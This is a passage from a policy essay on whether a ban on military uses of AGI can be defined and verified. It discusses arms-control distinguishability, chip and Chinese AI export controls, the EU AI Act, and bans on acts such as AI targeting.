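A state that kept AGI out of weapons and command would avoid most of the risks in the first row. It would still face many of those in the second, because its scientists could unintentionally frighten a rival with a discovery. The two kinds of speed in the last row also need different remedies. A rule that commanders must wait an hour before retaliating would give them time to notice a mistake, but it would not slow an economy doubling every year.

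## Whether "military use" still means anything for AGI

A promise to keep AGI out of weapons could remove some of the risk of escalation, but governments would first have to agree on what counts as a military use. The argument that they can't do so usefully has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Most of what AGI would add to a state's security comes from research, industry and intelligence.
2. Those activities look the same whether their purpose is civilian or military.
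3. Therefore a ban on military uses would exclude little that matters.

A ban on "military use" that covers only weapons lets a state keep its research lead and its factories. Widening the ban to everything that makes a state stronger doesn't help much, because it would then cover power stations and universities, which no government would agree to give up.

### How much of the value lies outside weapons

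The claim about value has good support, since a lead in general abilities such as research and planning might be worth more than a lead in any one weapon. But that claim is about where an advantage comes from, and in several accounts, including Aschenbrenner's, the leader still has to turn the advantage into weapons. A state that didn't build them could become very rich, but it couldn't disarm anybody. A ban on building them would therefore be a significant limit for as long as the state kept to it.

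The value of a ban on military use then depends on how long it takes to convert civilian capacity to military use. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 and didn't reach its target of one bomber an hour until 1944, even though it was one of the world's best mass producers. Robots might shorten that to months, which would still give rivals some warning. But a model that finds software flaws for defenders can be switched to finding them for attackers within hours, which would give rivals almost no warning.

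Intelligence gathering fits the premise poorly, because governments already tend to group it with defence. A ban on all national security uses would include spying on a rival's cabinet, but the rival would have trouble detecting violations.

### Distinguishability and integration

How similar civilian and military work look varies a great deal between technologies. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe studied how this affects arms control for 24 weapons technologies, describing each with two variables.

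Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether the military version is developed differently, where it is deployed, and how quickly someone could convert the civilian version to military use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

Low distinguishability means states need closer inspection to catch cheating, and high integration means inspectors will see secrets unrelated to the agreement. Suppose 10 of a country's 1,000 data centres do banned work. Outside monitoring catches 9 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 990. Inspectors would have to enter about 58 sites, and about 49 of those would be doing no banned work but would be full of commercial and military secrets. If monitoring wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the 990, inspectors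 would need to visit about 10 sites, nearly all of them doing banned work.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: treaties limited them | Warships: the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited them without inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: states accepted intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons: no agreed limits |

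Countries can tolerate nuclear inspections because a visitor to a nuclear power station learns little about their tanks or aircraft. Neither superpower could accept equivalent inspections of its spacecraft. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to sabotage it, so in the late 1970s Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. The United States refused, but it couldn't find an acceptable way to prove that the shuttle was harmless.

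Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner of the table a "dead zone" for arms control. The treaty banning biological weapons comes closest to being an exception, but it has no system for verifying compliance. Vaynman and Volpe also place AI in the dead zone in their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Military AI may differ from civilian AI only in its code and data, and inspectors who examined those could learn about many other weapons and products.

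This is a reasonable inference, but Vaynman and Volpe's historical cases don't test it directly. The 24 technologies are all weapons or vehicles that carry weapons. Vaynman and Volpe left out enabling technologies such as electricity, which AI resembles more, partly because states had little to gain from limiting them. The lack of a treaty on electricity is therefore weak evidence about whether a treaty on AI is possible.

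*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the same ideas to the large data centres that train AI. They are easy to find, but one cluster may serve scientists, paying customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. A rival could use records of chip use to infer how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power. Better AI would help monitors detect violations, but it would also help them draw such inferences from harmless-looking data, so a state might share less.

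The agreement Daley examines would require the United States and China to declare in advance every training run above a certain size, whatever its purpose. This would give each side some warning, but not of improvements that come from letting an existing model reason for longer.

### Making military AI recognisable by design

Vaynman and Volpe think governments can change how easy it is to tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, and an American proposal to freeze missile numbers failed partly because it required inspections of both. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in underground silos while space rockets still stood on open launch pads. American intelligence could now tell them apart, and the United States stopped asking for inspections.

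They want the leading AI states and companies to form a "cartel" that would do something similar on purpose. Members would put verifiable digital marks in military AI systems, run them on special chips or isolated networks, and require the systems to explain their decisions in a form people can check. Countries that wanted advanced military AI from a member would have to adopt the same standards. Companies might join to avoid losing customers. American chemical firms supported the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

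The rocket precedent is weaker than it looks. The superpowers put missiles in silos to protect them from attack, and by luck this also made them distinguishable from civilian rockets. With AI, military interests seem to make that distinction harder to draw. Armed forces want the best commercial models quickly, and the Pentagon's 30-day deadline for adopting them leaves little time to build a separate military version.

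A digital mark would also identify only systems whose owners had chosen to mark them. An unmarked model might be civilian or secretly military. The mark could still help if inspectors were allowed to examine weapons, because an unmarked model inside a missile would prove that its owner had cheated. But inspectors would need access to the missile's software, which is among the things armed forces least want to show.

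The most serious problem is that Vaynman and Volpe make their proposal depend on two conditions. Cheating must bring only a small and short-lived advantage, and the first state with AGI must not gain a large ability to eliminate its rivals. They accept that the temptation to cheat could prevent any agreement if those conditions fail. The cartel therefore offers little protection if AGI gives a state a decisive advantage, though it might work otherwise.

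### A battery for cars and drones

Suppose an AI system discovers a battery cell that stores 500 watt-hours per kilogram, about twice as much as a good cell in today's electric cars. A car with 300 kg of today's cells might travel 450 km on a charge. With the same weight of the new cells, it could travel about 900 km.

The discovery does the same for an electric aircraft. In steady flight, its range is roughly:

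range = e × η × (L/D) × f / g

Here e is the energy stored per kilogram of battery, η is the share of that energy that the motor and propeller turn into useful work, L/D is the ratio of lift to drag, f is the battery's share of the total weight, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula is the same for an attack drone and a drone that maps forests. For a small drone with η = 0.7, L/D = 10 and f = 0.3, the old cells give a range of about 193 km and the new ones about 385 km. With the new cells, an attack drone that doesn't need to return could reach targets in an area four times as large.

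| Step | Is it a military use? | Who could tell |
|---|---|---|
| The AI searches for new materials | Only if it is for a military customer | The customer, and perhaps the AI company |
| A laboratory makes and tests cells | Only if it is for a military customer | The laboratory's managers and funders |
| A factory makes cells for cars | No | Its customers |
| A drone maker orders cells for an army's drones | Yes | The buyer, and the seller if it knows the customer |
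| The army fits warheads and trains operators | Yes | The army, its suppliers and possibly foreign spies |
| A drone hits a target | Yes | The people it attacks |

If a car company paid for the research, military use most naturally begins with the order for the army's drones. American export rules are similar, since their definition of "military end use" includes building a product into a weapon and helping to develop one. But if the army had paid for the original search, the work would have been military from the start, even with the same experiments.

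An outsider would find it very hard to tell these cases apart. The drone maker might ask for cells that work in extreme cold, but so might a company that inspects pipelines in winter. The drone maker might also not need special cells, since many small attack drones in Ukraine fly on ordinary commercial batteries. A foreign government watching by satellite would see a battery factory and perhaps, much later, a drone test.

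A government can avoid these questions by regulating the battery itself. In October 2025 China announced export controls on lithium-ion batteries that store at least 300 watt-hours per kilogram, then suspended them a month later. The new cell stores well over that amount, so the controls would have applied whether it was going into a family car or a weapon.

People disagree about when military use begins partly because they are classifying different things. They may mean a capability (what the battery can do), a programme (work that someone funds and directs towards a goal) or an act of deployment (sending a particular drone to attack). The sceptical argument is much more convincing about capabilities than about acts.

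### Classifying a capability

American chip controls show how hard it is to regulate a general capability by its purpose. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China to slow its military modernisation. But the rule set limits on processing power and on how fast chips exchange data, so a Chinese hospital needed a licence just as a missile laboratory did. The US government evidently doubted that it could keep the chips from military users once they had arrived in China. Nvidia responded with a version of its leading chip that had slower connections and fell just below the limit. This changed the chip's legal status but did not restrict it to civilian use.

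*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that this approach confuses the power of an AI system with its danger as a weapon. Ukraine's armed forces use models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models. These run on computers about a fourteenth as powerful as Nvidia's H200 data-centre chip. A limit on large models or powerful chips would not cover them, but it would cover a huge model that answers customers' questions about their phone bills.

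China's draft export controls of October 2026 contain limits of the same kind. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a Chinese magazine article, reports that exporting a model's core technology would need permission if the model met any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

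The first figure matches the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. None of the three conditions mentions weapons. Several Chinese commercial models, including Kimi K3, exceed the parameter limit, while a drone's targeting model with 10 million parameters would be at 1/200,000 of the limit.

Some capabilities are easier to classify. The Chinese draft would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating and altering malicious code, but only restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws. This distinction is sensible because defenders need to find flaws far more often than they need new malware. Gupta and Reddie also mention a Chinese-made dataset for training AI to recognise radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers, whose contents make its military purpose clear.

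AGI would remove many of these clues. A general system could recognise a destroyer without special training, and the same copy could both write malware and fix software flaws. The sceptical argument is therefore stronger for AGI than for the narrow AI that armies already use.

Gupta and Reddie want governments to judge weaponisation by a system's effects rather than its size. Their approach comes from the law of armed conflict, under which states must review whether they could use a new weapon lawfully. By their definition, AI is weaponised if someone intentionally uses it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, to gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or to make either much easier. It also counts as weaponised if it has an "objective immediate capability" to do these things, whatever its developer intended. Regulators would test for this capability directly, for example by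 checking in an isolated environment whether a model could write a working attack on software.

This works well for a small targeting model, which would count as weaponised however little computing power it used. It works less well for AGI, because a system that can do most cognitive work could probably meet many of the tests for weaponisation as soon as it was finished. Nearly every AGI would then count as a weapon, even one used only to design batteries. Gupta and Reddie would exempt a large model with benign uses if there were no credible way to misuse it, but it's hard to imagine an AGI that met that condition.

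They would also exempt a crop-monitoring model that needed substantial retraining to find military targets. But Vaynman and Volpe worry that someone could turn a network of farm drones into a reconnaissance swarm within hours. The two views are compatible if retraining is slow today and AI makes it fast. An exemption based on how much work conversion takes would then cover fewer models as AI improved, even if the models themselves did not change.

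### Classifying a programme

A military programme leaves more evidence than a capability does, because it has a customer, a budget, contracts and people who know what they are working on. Governments routinely use this evidence to apply different rules to military work.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, doesn't apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells one system to both an army and hospitals, the company has to follow the Act, but the army's own use remains outside it. If an army later gives a purely military system to the police, the Act begins to apply. The Act can treat identical technology differently in these cases because its coverage depends on who is using the system and why.

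An AGI product would rarely qualify for this exclusion, because the company that built it would want to sell it to everyone. A version used only by a defence ministry could qualify. The category would then still have a practical effect, but not a reassuring one, since the exclusion frees military systems from the Act's safety requirements.

China's draft also classifies technology by the programme it was built for. It would require permission to export agent technology that meets certain performance thresholds, such as breaking a task into at least 20 steps with high accuracy. It would ban exports of high-performing agents built specifically or mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, explains that how strictly the state controls a technology depends on where it is used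 and whom it serves.

Beijing can apply such a rule because it knows, or can find out, what its own defence contractors are building. It has less information about foreign buyers. While the draft is under consideration, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies and state the intended use, according to China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026). A buyer who wanted the technology for weapons could state a different use.

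The draft also makes more sense as a way to keep valuable technology in China than as a way to stop foreign military use. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that it would not cover access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, or technology already released as open source. A foreign army could therefore download an open Chinese model or pay to use a closed one online without breaching the controls, while a foreign car maker might need a licence to install the closed one on its own computers.

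American policy has gone back and forth on whether to trust information about customers. In January 2025 the Biden administration proposed a worldwide system that gave allies easier access to chips than other countries. Within four months the Trump administration announced that it would scrap the system, and in December 2025 it allowed sales of H200 chips to approved customers in China in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie think it did so partly because Washington had never defined the military harm it wanted to prevent, so the sales had no test to pass. A definition would have made the decision harder to defend, but a government that wanted the revenue might have allowed the sales anyway.

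These rules support a limited reply to the sceptic's claim that the activities look the same. A government can usually tell which of its own programmes are military, and a supplier often can too. But a rival, whom an international promise is supposed to reassure, usually can't, because the activities do look the same in satellite images.

### Classifying an act of deployment

Deployment is the easiest case to classify. When an army uses AGI to choose a target and fires at it, that is a military use, even if the same model also helps design car batteries. The intentional-use part of Gupta and Reddie's definition covers such cases without any test of the model's size or general ability.

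Contracts can also rely on the distinction. In their dispute over Claude, the Pentagon and Anthropic had to decide only which uses to permit, and could do so without classifying the model itself as civilian or military.

Cyber operations are harder to classify as military or civilian. A power company, a criminal and a foreign army might all use the same software to search the company's network for flaws. The main difference is who owns the network and whether the owner agreed to the search. The people running the software usually know this, but a victim may take months to discover the intrusion and may never learn who was responsible.

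The role of AI in an attack may be unclear even when the attack itself is obvious. Missiles hit the school in Minab, but months later it was still unclear how much AI had contributed to the strike. A ban on letting AI choose targets would be hard to enforce if outsiders could see only the explosion. States would need records of each targeting decision, and the accused military would control those records.

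For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments focus on regulating behaviour instead of possession. But other states can then respond only after the damage is done. That may be acceptable for a drone strike, but it would be useless against a disarming first strike, which would leave the victim little to respond with.

The United States and China have already made one commitment of this kind, agreeing to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. AsiaOne reports that in September 2026 they also set up a dialogue and a communications channel for incidents involving advanced AI. Neither can check the nuclear commitment by inspecting the other's command centres, but both know which act it forbids, and each has its own reasons not to let software start a nuclear war.

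The 1963 nuclear test ban shows what a ban on some acts can achieve. Early that year the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on tests, while the United States wanted seven, because instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed with Britain later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. It ended the three countries' open-air tests, which had spread radioactive fallout around the world, but didn't stop any of them from developing new warheads.
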